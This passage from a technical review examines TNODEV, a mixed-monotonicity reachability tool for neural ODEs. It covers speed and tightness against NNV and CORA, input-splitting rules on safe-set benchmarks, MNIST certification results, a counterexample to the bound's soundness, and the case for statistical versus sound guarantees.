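| TNODEV | 2.031 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 | 0.040 | 2.16 |
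| CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 | 0.022 | 12.34 |

TNODEV was 7 to 83 times as fast as the other tools. Its enclosure of the spiral was about four times as wide as theirs, as one would expect for a rotating set. Its enclosure of the attractor was smaller than NNV's, but the comparison uses the box around NNV's star set, and the star set itself may be smaller.

The times warrant more caution because TNODEV gets its first tube from CORA, and Sayed and colleagues do not say whether the 0.30 seconds include that step. Their later runs suggest that the 0.30 seconds may exclude it. With MSIR, TNODEV bounded three boxes of the nonlinear spiral in 10.8 seconds and nine boxes of the attractor in 34.5 seconds, or nearly four seconds per box. NNV needed 4.2 seconds per bound on the spiral and 2.2 on the attractor. Start-up and the search for counterexamples surely explain part of TNODEV's increase from 0.30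 seconds, but if the tube accounts for much of it, most of the speed advantage disappears.

### Safe-set benchmarks

The second part of the evaluation ran the full loop on six problems, with limits of 5,000 iterations and two hours. The table gives the number of boxes bounded and the total time. Runs marked "unknown" reached one of the limits, and all others ended with SAFE.

| Problem (dimensions) | Naive | MSIR | ING |
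|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral (2) | 31; 6.8 s | 29; 6.5 s | 5,000; 13 min (unknown) |
| Nonlinear spiral (2) | 5; 15.6 s | 3; 10.8 s | 11; 47.0 s |
| Fixed-point attractor (5) | 17; 53.8 s | 9; 34.5 s | 3; 53.8 s |
| Cartpole (12) | 2,037; 2.7 min | 63; 56 s | 5,000; 54 min (unknown) |
| Cruise control, linear (8) | 15; 4.8 min | 7; 2.7 min | 1,087; 2 h (unknown) |
| Cruise control, nonlinear (8) | 41; 20.0 min | 37; 29.6 min | 607; 2 h (unknown) |

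MSIR proved every property and was the fastest rule on five of the six problems. ING made the best cuts on the attractor but failed on four problems. Two of those are linear, and the cartpole's input box is only 0.0002 wide. Both facts are consistent with the flaw described above. Sayed and colleagues attribute the failures to the extra bounds and poor local choices. Extra bounds alone cannot explain the failure on the linear spiral, where ING used up 5,000 iterations on a problem that the naive rule finished in 31.

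The proofs are valid, but the problems were not very demanding. Sayed and colleagues chose the safe sets for the spirals themselves. For cruise control, they widened the speed ranges because a single bound had already proved the standard version. On the cartpole, the safe set is at least 150 times as wide as the input box in every dimension, and the paper gives no time horizon, so the result can't be compared with the two-second tubes from 2022. No run in the table ended with FALSIFIED.

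### What splitting can and cannot repair

For the two-neuron spiral at t = 1, the box around all the pieces' bounds shrinks as follows.

| Parts per side | Boxes | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±0.100 |
| 2 | 4 | ±0.075 |
| 4 | 16 | ±0.063 |
| 10 | 100 | ±0.056 |
| True range | | ±0.051 |

Each time the number of parts per side doubles, the excess halves. This takes four times as many boxes in two dimensions, which is practical for a tool 14 times as fast as NNV, but 4,096 times as many in twelve. Cutting every side of a twelve-dimensional box once requires 8,191 bounds in all, which exceeds TNODEV's limit of 5,000 iterations.

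TNODEV succeeded on the cartpole because it did not have to split the input box along every coordinate. MSIR finished with 32 boxes, as many as splitting five coordinates once each would produce. Splitting works in higher dimensions when few coordinates cause the error and the splitting rule selects them. For an image in which all 784 pixels matter, splitting once per pixel would produce more than 10²³⁵ boxes.

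Another way to avoid splitting is to make the model easier to bound, as provable training did for GAINS. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds mixed monotonicity into the network's architecture and tests it on functions and small dynamical systems, including a pendulum.

### Handwritten digits

The third part of the evaluation used two of the convolutional MNIST classifiers from *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. Sayed and colleagues tried to certify 50 images against changes of up to ±0.5 to every pixel, on a 0–255 scale.

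| Classifier (states in ODE block) | Tool | Certified | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (676) | NNV 2.0 | 49 of 50 | 10.8 |
| Small (676) | TNODEV, fast mode | 29 of 50 | 2.2 |
| Small (676) | TNODEV, tight mode | 29 of 50 | 23.0 |
| Medium (1,690) | NNV 2.0 | 50 of 50 | 166.4 |
| Medium (1,690) | TNODEV, fast mode | 30 of 50 | 0.8 |
| Medium (1,690) | TNODEV, tight mode | 30 of 50 | 35.9 |

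At ±1, TNODEV certified one image in 50 on each classifier, while NNV still certified 49 and 50.

We can learn little about mixed monotonicity from these results, because TNODEV did not use it here. When Sayed and colleagues tried it with every pixel perturbed, it certified no images. With a single pixel perturbed, it took about 26 minutes per image. These trials weaken their 2025 suggestion that mixed monotonicity particularly suits high-dimensional systems. They instead used the exact solution of the linear ODE block, x(T) = Mx(0) + c, and computed the smallest box around the result. NNV handled the layers before and after the block, and neither tool split the input.

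Sayed and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the box after the ODE block, which was seven to eight times as wide as the box before it. Part of the gap probably arises earlier, when both TNODEV modes convert NNV's star set to a box at the block's input. The star set records that many features depend on the same pixels, and the conversion discards this information. The two modes differ only in how tightly they compute each feature's range.

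TNODEV could also avoid the loss after the block without using a richer kind of set. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the block returns y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each output lies in [−2, 2], so a box puts y₁ + y₂ in [−4, 4]. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. The layer after the ODE block is linear too, so TNODEV could multiply the two matrices first and bound each difference between class scores directly.

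### Is the bound sound?

The doubled system needs a numerical solver. Meyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their toolbox neglects the errors of its Runge–Kutta solver, and TNODEV uses a later version of that toolbox. Unless the new version adds an error term, the SAFE verdicts are proofs only up to solver error (see the GAINS section). This error is probably tiny on these short, smooth problems.

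A more serious problem is that the limits l and u may leave the first tube even though no true trajectory does. The decomposition function is valid only where the Jacobian bounds hold, and Coogan warns that the result applies only while the doubled system stays in that region. Sayed and colleagues take the bounds from CORA's tube and require only that the bounds exist.

The bound can then be wrong. Let

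dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁, dx₃/dt = sin(10x₁),

with x₁ and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1] and x₃ = 0 at the start. The true x₁ never leaves ±0.142. On that range sin(10x₁) increases, so a tight tube leads to g₃ = sin(10x₁). The upper limit of x₁, however, grows as 0.1eᵗ and soon passes 0.157, where the sine starts to fall. At t = 1.84 the method gives an upper limit of 0.47 for x₃, but the trajectory from (0.1, 0.1, 0) reaches 1.69.

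It is unclear whether this affected any published verdict. The published algorithm does not check for the problem, which is more likely with a wide box like the one on the nonlinear spiral. An easy fix is to restrict l and u to the tube before evaluating g. This is safe because every true state lies in the tube, and it would also tighten the bounds.

### Do statistical bounds suffice for safety?

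Sayed and colleagues reject SLR and GoTube for safety-critical systems, on the grounds that any non-zero probability of missing unsafe behaviour is unacceptable.

Advocates of statistical methods reply that a sound bound is useless for certification if it grows too large. Neubauer points to GoTube's longer horizons, and on the ten-second cartpole, LRT-NG's enclosure was sound but infinite, so it was useless. TNODEV had a milder form of this problem when it failed to decide 49 of 50 images at ±1.

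Both sides have a point, but a statistical tube that misses an unsafe state is more dangerous than an UNKNOWN result, because the user knows that UNKNOWN means the proof is missing but cannot tell the faulty tube from a correct one. GoTube is also a weak example of the statistical approach because its stated confidence is poorly supported. Scenario and holdout bounds are better founded, but only for random noise.

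The zero-risk standard is also stricter than TNODEV itself meets, given the neglected solver error and the gap in the use of the tube.

The two kinds of guarantee can be combined. When TNODEV stops with UNKNOWN, the boxes already marked safe cover a known share of the input set. Suppose that share is 90%, and that 459 fresh random inputs from the undecided boxes all end in the safe set. The scenario formula then gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of the undecided part is unsafe, which is at most 0.1% of the whole input set.
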